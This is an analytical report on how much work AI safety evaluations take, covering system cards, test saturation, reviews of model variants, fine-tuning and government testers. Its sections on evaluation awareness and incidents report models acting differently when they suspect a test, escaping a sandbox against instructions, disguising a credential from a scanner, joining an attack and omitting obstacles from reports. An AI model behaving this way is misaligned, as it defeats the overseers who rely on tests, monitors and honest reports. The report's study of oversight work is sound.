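*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian institute Simula, examines what the cards leave out. It compares the June card with four of Anthropic's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because these depended on internal software, private scoring methods, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to customers. Simula found the same practices at the other companies,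 and judged that Anthropic gave more information than they did about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination (a model seeing test answers during training). But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, and readers of the card cannot tell whether it had stopped checking for those problems or only stopped describing the checks.

The analysis also shows that a finding's length indicates little about its importance. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers thought Anthropic had reported this with too little emphasis, under a reassuring headline. A page count gives such a result no more weight than a paragraph about web crawlers, even though it can require weeks of further investigation.

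### Counting tests instead of pages

A better method is to compare two cards and sort the tests in the later one into three groups: those carried over from the earlier card, those rebuilt from earlier tests, and those that are new. Carried-over tests mostly need computing time and someone to check the results. Rebuilt and new tests also need staff to design them, write the tasks and scoring rules, and make sure they work.

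The table applies this method to the cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, published eight weeks apart. It counts each safety test, or group of tests, that has its own heading in the contents of the Opus 5 card, and leaves out general capabilities and model welfare.

| Subject | Carried over | Rebuilt | Absent from the Opus 4.8 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and AI research | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Hacking | 3 | 0 | 8 |
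| Harmful requests, wellbeing and bias | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Agents | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Alignment | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **34** | **3** | **11** |

About 70 per cent of the headings carried over. The three rebuilt tests are an updated influence campaign exercise, a new set of conversations about elections, and LinuxArena, which appears to replace an earlier test called Minimal-LinuxBench. The count is approximate because staff may have rewritten the questions under an unchanged heading, and one heading can cover several tests.

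The last column overstates how much Anthropic had to build. Anthropic identifies two of the eleven, the hacking benchmarks CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym, as newly added. UK AISI carried out another. At least four more had precedents in cards other than Opus 4.8's. Anthropic had reported AI research tasks and measures of research speed for Opus 4.6, and had attacked its own hacking safeguards, with outside help, for Fable 5. A careful count would therefore require checking all the recent cards, not only the previous one in the same product line.

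About twenty headings from the Opus 4.8 card have no direct counterpart in the Opus 5 card. They include tests of whether the model could keep a password secret and whether it would refuse to help with AI safety research. Most of the missing headings come from the alignment section. The Opus 5 card is 53 pages shorter overall, and that section accounts for 32 of those pages. Some of the missing tests returned in the Fable 5.1 card less than six weeks later, including one of how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Bringing them back probably took little work because Anthropic had already built them.

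The mix of old and new tests can matter more than the total number. Suppose that rerunning an existing test takes staff 10 hours and building a new one takes 200. Rerunning 48 tests would take 480 hours. If staff had to build five of the 48 from scratch, the work would take 1,430 hours, about three times as long, although the card would list the same number of tests. These hours are invented, but new tests add substantially to the work whenever building a test takes much longer than rerunning one. How quickly tests need replacing therefore has a large effect on h.

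### Why tests need replacing

Tests become less useful as models saturate them. By the time of Opus 4.6, all of Anthropic's hacking tests were saturated. The model solved nearly every challenge in the public benchmark Cybench when given 30 attempts. It scored only 66 per cent on another benchmark, CyberGym, but Anthropic considered that saturated too. In internal testing, staff had also seen the model do things that none of the benchmarks measured. The company concluded that it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress.

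Anthropic replaced its hacking tests quickly. The hacking section of the February card covers five categories of challenges, Cybench, and outside testing by CAISI. None of these has a heading in the corresponding section for Opus 4.8, sixteen weeks later. Anthropic instead reported on tests of finding and exploiting flaws in software, including the Firefox browser, and kept CyberGym, which had been in the general capabilities section in February. CyberGym was gone by July, and CyScenarioBench, which was new in July, is missing from the September card.

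The rebuilt influence campaign test may have stayed useful for only a few weeks. In July, a version of Opus 5 without safeguards scored well below the level needed to run a campaign on its own. In September, the equivalent version of the more capable Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Assessors spend time on a test even when the result is inconclusive, and they then have to find a better one.

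Old and new tests can also overlap, which temporarily adds work. Anthropic wrote harder sets of harmful and harmless requests for Opus 4.6 because models scored almost perfectly on the existing ones. It reported both versions and added tests on self-harm and eating disorders. The section on safeguards grew from 11 pages to 27, then shrank to 17 by Opus 4.8, when the harder sets no longer had their own headings.

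Governments have had the same problem. UK AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model can break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models, since there were no active defenders and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the result came only eight months after a model first took over the small network.

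Assessors sometimes replace a test that is no longer informative with judgement, as Anthropic did in assessing AI research ability. Anthropic could easily rule out a dangerous level of ability in models that scored below a certain threshold. Opus 4.5 had "just barely reached" that threshold, and Anthropic also relied on a survey of 18 employees. For Opus 4.6, judgement and a survey of 16 employees became the main evidence. For Mythos 5, Anthropic no longer based its decision on the research tasks and reported them only to show the trend. Mowshowitz described what remained as "mostly a vibe check".

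The evidence that replaced test scores includes the model's position on a long-term capability trend and measures of how fast Anthropic's own research is moving. Staff also collect cases in which the model falls short of a human researcher. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 devotes ten pages to five such cases, in which the model invented results, ignored corrections or skipped easy checks. A program can rerun a benchmark overnight, but experienced researchers have to recognise these cases and find new ones for the next model. Saturation can therefore shift work from machines to people even when no one builds a new test.

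METR has changed its methods in a similar way. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The tasks were too easy to show this, and METR would have had to develop more hard ones to find the model's limits through testing alone. Instead, it based its conclusion partly on trends and a little information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and used its own tests as supporting evidence. The questionnaire and interview remained important for Mythos 5.2, but METR also gave weight to the model's strong result on one METR task, a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget. With this approach, METR doesn't have to build as many tests, but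 someone at Anthropic has to compile the scores and answer the questions.

### Models that recognise tests

A test can also lose value if the model realises it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 for this reason, and the problem has grown since. In December, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in one of its tests, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

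Anthropic also measures whether such suspicions affect what the model does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a specific choice. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 per cent of transcripts reached this level for Mythos 5.2. The share was 32 per cent for Opus 5 in July, then 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 in September. The 43 per cent figure is consistent with UK AISI's because wondering about a test is a much lower bar than acting on the suspicion.

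As cheema points out, Anthropic's figure does not show which way the behaviour changed, or by how much. It would matter little if a model became slightly more polite in 43 per cent of conversations, but the audit would be nearly worthless if the model hid an intention to deceive. To find out, assessors have to compare the model's behaviour with and without the suspicion.

Anthropic has tried suppressing the internal signals that represent a model's awareness of being tested, then running the tests again. The system card for Opus 4.6 covers four sets of these repeated tests, on the general behavioural audit, harmful actions by agents, deception and flattery, and knowledge of biology. It also estimates how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it. Together, the repeated tests and the estimate fill eight pages. Rerunning a test takes little staff time, but someone has to find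 the right signals in each new model, check that suppressing them does not damage the model in other ways, and interpret the difference in results. This work is needed only because models can tell a test from ordinary use.

### What an evaluation costs

Most published costs are for running tests, and they can be low. UK AISI reported a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the institute's hardest network. At that rate, thirty attempts, the number Anthropic allowed Opus 4.6 on its hacking challenges, would cost about $5,000. Anthropic charges customers $40 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that Fable 5.2 produces, and its own cost is presumably lower.

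Benchmark runs take little effort to repeat, so one assessment can include thousands. For one software benchmark, Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on 89 tasks 15 times each, or 1,335 runs, spread over three batches to even out random variation. For another, it averaged 25 trials on each of 500 problems, or 12,500 runs. The staff time behind these runs depends mainly on how often something breaks, rather than on how many there are.

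Tests with people take far more labor per result. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had six two-person teams of biologists work on a demanding research problem for 16 hours with the model's help, which took up to 192 hours of specialists' time before any grading. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, the November card for Mythos 5.2 describes two 16-hour exercises with 16 participants each, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. Together they could have taken 512 hours of participants' time. Participants also had significant problems with the software, some of them unrelated to the model's ability. These exercises differ from the 400-hour trial for Opus 4.6, so the numbers do not form a trend, but they give no sign that the demand for specialists is disappearing.

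Work that has to run for a set number of days is even harder to shorten. Anthropic held its first live, week-long prompt injection competition for Opus 4.8 and paid outsiders for the attacks they found. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1.

Uplift trials depend on a comparison with unaided people, which is becoming the most labor-intensive part. In the June exercise, each team spent two working days with Mythos 5. Expert graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI, so six control teams would have needed about 435 team-days in total. Anthropic used the graders' estimates instead of a measurement. As models become capable of longer projects, a proper control group takes longer too, even if the price of running the model falls.

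## Counting the reviews that follow a model's first assessment

Developers usually keep working on a model after its first assessment. They may update it, build products on it, adapt it for a profession or investigate why it misbehaved, and each of these can require another review. In the workload formula, V is the number of reviews per model, including the first. OpenAI's publications are the most useful for estimating V because the company often documents these reviews separately.

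### Nine reviews of GPT-6

The GPT-6 family had nine reviews in eleven weeks, starting with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Later in September, OpenAI added an appendix on two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another on an agent product called dots. In October it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on an update to those two models; the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra; and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. The other two reviews covered a second Luna update and GPT-6 Cyber.

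| Date (2026) | Subject | Form | New name in the main series? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | System card | Yes |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Appendix to the Astra card | Yes |
| 29 September | dots, an always-on agent | Appendix to the Astra card | No |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, updated | Separate update | No |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster and cheaper model | Addendum | Yes |
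| 29 October | GPT-6 Luna, updated | Addendum | No |
| 30 October | GPT-Rosalind-6, for life sciences | Addendum | No |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber, for finding software vulnerabilities | System card | No |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | System card | Yes |

GPT-6 Cyber belongs in the table because it is an Astra model (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes it as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set.

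Four of the nine reviews accompanied a launch in the sense used for R, so V is 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25. GPT-6.1 Sol may have been a fifth launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* compares Terra's price with Sol's, but none of the nine titles mentions Sol. Including Sol would lower V to 1.8, or to 2 if it had its own review. Treating all of GPT-6 as a single model would give a V of nine and an R of one. The choice matters little as long as the same rule applies to both factors, because the number of reviews is R × V, which is nine either way.

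Counting from a company's own list can cause more serious errors. The eight recent documents on OpenAI's deployment safety page include only five of these nine reviews, because the list omits both flagship cards and has no separate entries for the appendices. The other three documents cover ChatGPT Images 2.6, the voice product GPT-Live-1.1 and a classifier for child sexual abuse images. These belong to other product lines and do not raise V for GPT-6, but OpenAI still needs people to review them.

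OpenAI also revises documents after publishing them, and a count of reviews leaves out this work. In September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test, and rewrote the section on whether the model reasons about how its work will be graded.

### How much of the first assessment returns

The nine reviews differ greatly in size. OpenAI did not test Luna for the Critical level of biological risk because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High, the next level down. For both Sol and Luna, OpenAI kept the safeguards it had built for the GPT-5.6 models.

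Other parts of the same review were substantial. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Sol's behaviour on 50,319 internal coding tasks and found 42 cases of more serious misbehaviour, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also updated five of its alignment tests and ran the new versions on Astra, which it had already released, so reviewing two new models created work on an existing one.

Assessments of specialised models focus on the model's own field. The table of contents of the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum lists eight tests of biological and chemical risk, including the four that OpenAI uses to check for the Critical level. The Terra addendum covers a much wider range of topics, including image inputs, health advice, prompt injection and deception.

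Repeating old tests can turn up new problems, even when a model's version number has changed only slightly. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's main findings on the November models. OpenAI found that they resisted jailbreaks less well and adjusted how they respond to high-risk requests. They were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports on finished work. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which required closer monitoring.

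The standard set of tests has also grown. By the time of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI had added mental health and emotional reliance to the tests it runs before every release. In August 2026, OpenAI published its first results from tests for users under 18, in a review of updates to GPT-5.6. The October reviews of Sol, Luna and Terra include under-18 and mental health tests. Each addition adds work to later reviews, even those of minor updates. But OpenAI also stopped using two older prompt injection tests before Astra because recent models had saturated them.

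### What changes when a model becomes a product

Deploying the same model in a new setting can make old results unreliable. A model with tools can act as well as reply, so OpenAI checks both what Astra writes and what it does, and separately tests chats in which the model can use connected services. An agent's permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do, so an agent that can read a calendar needs less scrutiny than one that can also send email and spend money.

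A change of users can also require another review. OpenAI sets stricter limits on some topics for teenagers and reduces refusals for approved security professionals, so it has to test both settings. Products that read websites or incoming email need prompt injection tests because strangers can put instructions in that text.

Longer tasks have recently made models harder to assess. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work unattended for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way around them. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Tests lasting a few minutes would be unlikely to reveal either problem.

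A model's knowledge of virology is the same whether a user reaches it through a chat window or by text message. A developer can usually reuse the results of earlier tests of such knowledge when it releases the model in a new product, unless the product gives the model tools that make it more capable.

OpenAI's review of dots is an example of a review that follows a model's first assessment. Each dot is an agent that runs on Astra and has its own cloud computer and browser. It handles recurring work, follows up by email, text message or Slack, and often delegates to other agents. The table groups the appendix's headings by what OpenAI did for each.

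| Treatment | Headings | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from Astra | 4 | Biological and chemical capability, hacking capability, safety training, design of the misuse monitors |
| Rerun or adapted | 9 | Five tests of honesty and obeying restrictions, conduct in realistic workplaces, messages from unknown agents, evading monitors, performance of the misuse monitors |
| New | 6 | Attacks by email, human red teaming, changing permissions, long chains of tasks, misleading notifications, the separate model that approves or blocks commands |

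Six of the fifteen subjects that OpenAI tested were new. In Anthropic's card for Opus 5, 11 of 48 headings had no counterpart in the Opus 4.8 card. The comparison is rough because the two companies organise their documents differently, but it suggests that a new product on an old model can require a larger share of new tests than a new model does.

Most of the repeated tests produced results similar to the first ones. In one, OpenAI gave Astra simulated deadlines of between four minutes and a year and measured how often it persisted after being warned not to. The rate stayed between 15 and 17 per cent, about the same as without a deadline. In a new, more informative test, OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks and checked whether it respected the limits of each. When OpenAI increased the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs with moderate violations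 rose from 8.6 to 19.7 per cent, but no run had a severe violation.

The email tests show why OpenAI still used human testers. Its automated attacker sent dots 16,600 malicious emails, out of 50,000 in total, and none of the attacks succeeded. But human testers, who impersonated colleagues and online services, found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for permission. OpenAI changed the rules for when dots must ask the user and retested some of the scenarios.

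Each review also requires paperwork, which running fewer tests reduces only a little. OpenAI wrote an internal report on the safeguards for Sol and Luna, and another for dots. Each time, its Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and leadership then decided whether the safeguards were sufficient.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in a single system card. The two share the same underlying model, so Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's alignment would be similar. This seems reasonable, because the safeguards that distinguish Fable are classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and block some of them.

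The classifiers needed their own testing. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for defeating them, and in more than 1,000 hours nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any request. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing period. The 1,000 hours are more than double the 400 hours that participants could have spent on the biology trial for Opus 4.6, but counting models or system cards would leave out this extra work.

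When the classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place, so Fable's safety on these topics depends partly on the earlier assessment of Opus 4.8. Anthropic also planned a third version for approved biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the hacking safeguards still in place. OpenAI might have published three documents about these three configurations. Document counts are therefore a poor way to compare V between companies, although they can show changes within one company if its publishing habits stay the same.

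### When one variant's results stand in for another's

Developers can skip some reviews by treating one variant's results as evidence about another. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with a setting that uses more computing power to work on a problem in parallel. OpenAI tests Pro separately only when the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

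The practice had already drawn criticism after the release of GPT-5.4 in March. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the ordinary version but not GPT-5.4 Pro. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the world's best system for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, and said they could find no public safety tests of it. They had noticed the gap after accidentally running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the ordinary GPT-5.2. The run cost $6,000 and produced a considerably higher score.

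Readers pointed out that Pro versions are probably the ordinary models with extra software around them, and that OpenAI had handled them this way since at least o3-pro. A correction was added. One commenter suggested that OpenAI might reason that users can build similar software themselves, so a model is safe to release only if it is safe with such software, including OpenAI's own. Mahajan still thought that Pro needed testing, since the danger comes from the whole system and OpenAI charges far more for Pro because it performs better. OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology because the ordinary version was close to the High threshold.

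Whether one variant's test results can safely replace tests of another depends largely on which variant is stronger. OpenAI could skip some of Luna's biology tests because a more capable model had already passed them. For Pro, the evidence comes from the ordinary version, which is weaker, so a low score does not put an upper limit on what Pro can do. The inference is still reasonable if the ordinary version falls far short of a threshold, or if OpenAI already applies the safeguards for the level above. It is weakest when the ordinary version scores just below a threshold. OpenAI's rule allows for separate tests in that case, but outsiders have to trust the company's judgement of when they are necessary.

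Testing Pro separately would mostly take computing power, since the automated tests already exist. Mahajan and the co-author thought one to three people at an existing organisation could run a standard set of tests on every major model released without a substantial card.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning produces far more model variants than developers launch themselves. Models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can weaken those refusals. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less, so a customer can weaken them unintentionally.

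Providers that offer fine-tuning can check the data before training and the model afterwards. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it screened customers' data with automated moderation, including a system based on GPT-4. It later added automatic safety tests of the fine-tuned models and blocked those that failed. Both kinds of check can miss harmful training. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues trained GPT-4 on examples that each looked harmless but together taught it to carry out encoded harmful requests.

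People could not review these fine-tuned models one by one. OpenAI said in April 2024 that its customers had already trained hundreds of thousands of them. Spending one hour on each of 100,000 models would occupy about 55 people for a year, and customers can retrain a model whenever their data changes. People therefore have to spend their time designing automatic checks and examining the few cases those checks flag. A provider can also avoid the work by not offering fine-tuning. TrustList's *GPT-6.1 Terra*, a software directory entry, lists that model as one customers cannot fine-tune. Developers cannot screen what others do with models whose weights can be downloaded.

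European law transfers responsibility to the customer only for very large modifications. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>, and hardly any customer's fine-tuning comes close. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples takes a negligible amount of computing, so staying below the threshold is little evidence that the safeguards still work. A count of the reports that the law requires would miss nearly all fine-tuned models.

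### Work that does not depend on launches

Some reviews are due on fixed dates. At their usual intervals, Anthropic's risk reports, its summaries of internal risks for California and its model report updates under the European code add up to roughly eight to ten documents a year. The same evidence can support several of these documents, but each one still needs someone to adapt the evidence to its requirements and someone to approve it. Outside reviews add more work, as when METR examined one of Anthropic's risk reports.

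Because this work would continue even if launches stopped, an analyst should add it to R × V × h as a separate amount instead of including it in V.

Other work grows with the number of users and agents. OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and planned to continue automated red teaming after launch. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, applies a fix and tests again. The company also monitors Astra's work with tools. When Astra is used internally, the monitoring system can page staff, who decide whether to stop the job. Even if the monitor checks everything automatically, more agents will probably mean more alerts for people to examine.

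### Investigating incidents

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers incident response and disclosure separately from the safeguards for research, internal use and public release. By 16 October 2026, the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*. The number of investigations may be lower because one investigation can cover several cases.

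In July, OpenAI described behaviour by its long-running model that its existing tests had not predicted. While testing the model on a public contest, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The contest's instructions said to submit them publicly, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. In another case, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

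OpenAI suspended access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to keep track of instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of the original situations with the new safeguards. Someone had to judge the actions that the monitor still missed, all of which were of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and kept adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Only OpenAI's staff had access to the model, so a count of public launches would not include any of this work.

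Outside organisations have also had to investigate. METR examined the July break-in at Hugging Face and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Just reading what all 1,200 agents did, at ten minutes each, would take about 200 hours.

In July, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software project during a UK AISI test. The institute replayed the scenario, varied what it told the model about the target, and ran newer Claude models for comparison. It published the results in October, and Anthropic published a separate assessment that month, so one test led to two investigations. Anthropic also reported in October on unintended actions by its models in other evaluations and in internal use, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Tests that depended on live websites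 would then have needed a replacement.

The dates are a poor measure of working hours because they include time spent waiting and writing. Still, UK AISI published its findings about three months after the incident, whereas METR had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1 before release. A single investigation can evidently occupy some specialists, at least part of the time, for longer than a pre-deployment test.

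Incidents also add work to later reviews. One of OpenAI's newer tests, which the company connects to the Hugging Face incident, gives a model a hard hacking problem and a tempting but forbidden shortcut, known as a honeypot. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the shortcut in 59.6 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna never did. OpenAI still ran the test again for dots and included it in the Terra review in October.

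## Counting tests by governments and independent evaluators

Government testers publish more about the size of their work than AI companies do. The British and American testing centres have both given totals for their tests, and their yearly funding is public. The British centre, UK AISI, also states roughly how many technical staff it has. An outsider can therefore estimate its tests per year and per person, which is not possible for any AI company. Comparing the two centres is harder because they count different things.

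### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the total at more than 30 between November 2023, when it opened, and December 2025. That leaves at least 15 models for the 13 months after the first year, or about 14 a year. Most of the 30-plus models were general-purpose language models, and some were open-source, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

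The pace of testing therefore hardly changed, while launches by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 11 in 2024 to 19 in 2025. If testing had grown as fast as launches, the total would have reached the mid-forties, and the institute would be unlikely to have described that as "over 30".

No total for 2026 seems to be public, but the AI Security Institute is known to have tested at least twelve models in about eleven months. Its blog covers work on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's system cards and the institute's December publications add Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2.

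Three of the twelve (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3) are Chinese, and Mythos Preview never had a general launch. The other eight account for eight of the roughly 22 launches by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, reports that the institute keeps much of its research private, so the true share is probably higher.

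The institute's staff has grown much faster than its count of models. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and the AI Security Institute's website now gives more than 100. That is a change from about one model a year for every two technical employees to one for every seven. (The newspaper put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, but the institute lists policy, operations and strategy teams in addition to its technical staff, so its own figure is probably the better one.)

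The tests have changed, so this does not mean that staff have become less productive. In September 2024, the institute described a common method of asking a model hundreds of questions and scoring the answers automatically. By May 2026, it was testing models on a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Staff have to build and maintain such a network before any model can attempt the attack.

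The institute also does much work besides testing models. Of about forty blog posts between February and October 2026, about six mainly report tests of named models. The rest cover topics such as new software for evaluators, experiments on testing methods, research grants and agreements with other governments. Dividing the number of models by the number of technical staff therefore understates how many tests each tester completes.

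The institute receives £66 million per financial year, and in October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million. If spread evenly over four years, this would add £30 million a year, or 45 per cent. Hiring more testers with the money is not simple, because pay below senior level is capped at £145,000 a year, and many of the people the institute hires have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

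### The US testing centre

The American centre, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Yet it has reported more tests. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

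The same announcement covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which gave the centre access to models from five developers. NIST had signed agreements with the other two, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. If the count of evaluations starts that month, the centre completed about 24 a year.

In April 2026, the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since. The Associated Press also reported other departures, without giving a number, and said officials had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money.

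The centre has also stopped publishing its findings, and in August Congress began asking why. The change seems to have come in the summer, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, and UK AISI posted a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. Testing may have continued since then, but outsiders cannot tell whether the pace before May has continued with fewer people.

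The centre's mandate also covers foreign systems, including how widely they are used and whether they contain backdoors, so not all of its work concerns new American models. Staff who assess a Chinese model could otherwise test a model from one of the five developers.

### Why the two totals use different units

A "model tested" and an "evaluation completed" can involve very different amounts of work. UK AISI counts models, so a model presumably adds one to the total whether the institute examines it for three days or returns to it for months. The US centre counts evaluations, both before and after release. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 separately for biology and hacking, which could count as two evaluations, and a further check after release could add a third.

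| Tester and period | Reported output | Rate per year | Technical staff | Output per technical employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, first year to November 2024 | 16 models | 16 | just over 30 (May 2024) | about 0.5 |
| UK AISI, next 13 months | at least 15 models | about 14 | more than 100 (latest figure) | about 0.14 |
| UK AISI, January to early December 2026 | at least 12 models | about 13 | more than 100 | about 0.13 |
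| US centre, August 2024 to May 2026 | more than 40 evaluations | about 24 | no public figure | unknown |

Dividing the budgets by these rates gives about £4.7 million per model in Britain and about $400,000 per evaluation in the United States. This more than tenfold difference is surely not all due to efficiency, since the British budget also pays for research and grants, and the American total may count one model several times.

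Adding the two totals would also be a mistake, because joint tests presumably appear in both. The two centres jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and Kimi K3 in 2026. A useful count would list each model, the risks examined, the days of access and the staff time, but neither centre publishes all of these.

### Executive Order 14409

Since June 2026, the US government has been building another route for testing models, mostly outside the centre. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns only one kind of dangerous ability, hacking.

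The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure before wider release.

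The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention NIST's testing centre. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves the resources for the new tests unclear. The order expands a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, but in a section on protecting government systems, not testing models. So the agencies may have to assign the testing to people who already have other duties.

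An unsigned draft had a review period of 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Even 30 days is longer than the average gap between Anthropic's launches from January to July 2026, which was 28 days. If every launch had needed a full review, the agencies would nearly always have had an Anthropic model to test, along with other companies' models. The actual load depends on how many models reach the secret threshold for review.

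The framework is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence, but developers may have less choice in practice. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations, and that it was doing so under pressure from the administration. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. When estimating workload, it seems safest to assume that the strongest models will go through the review.

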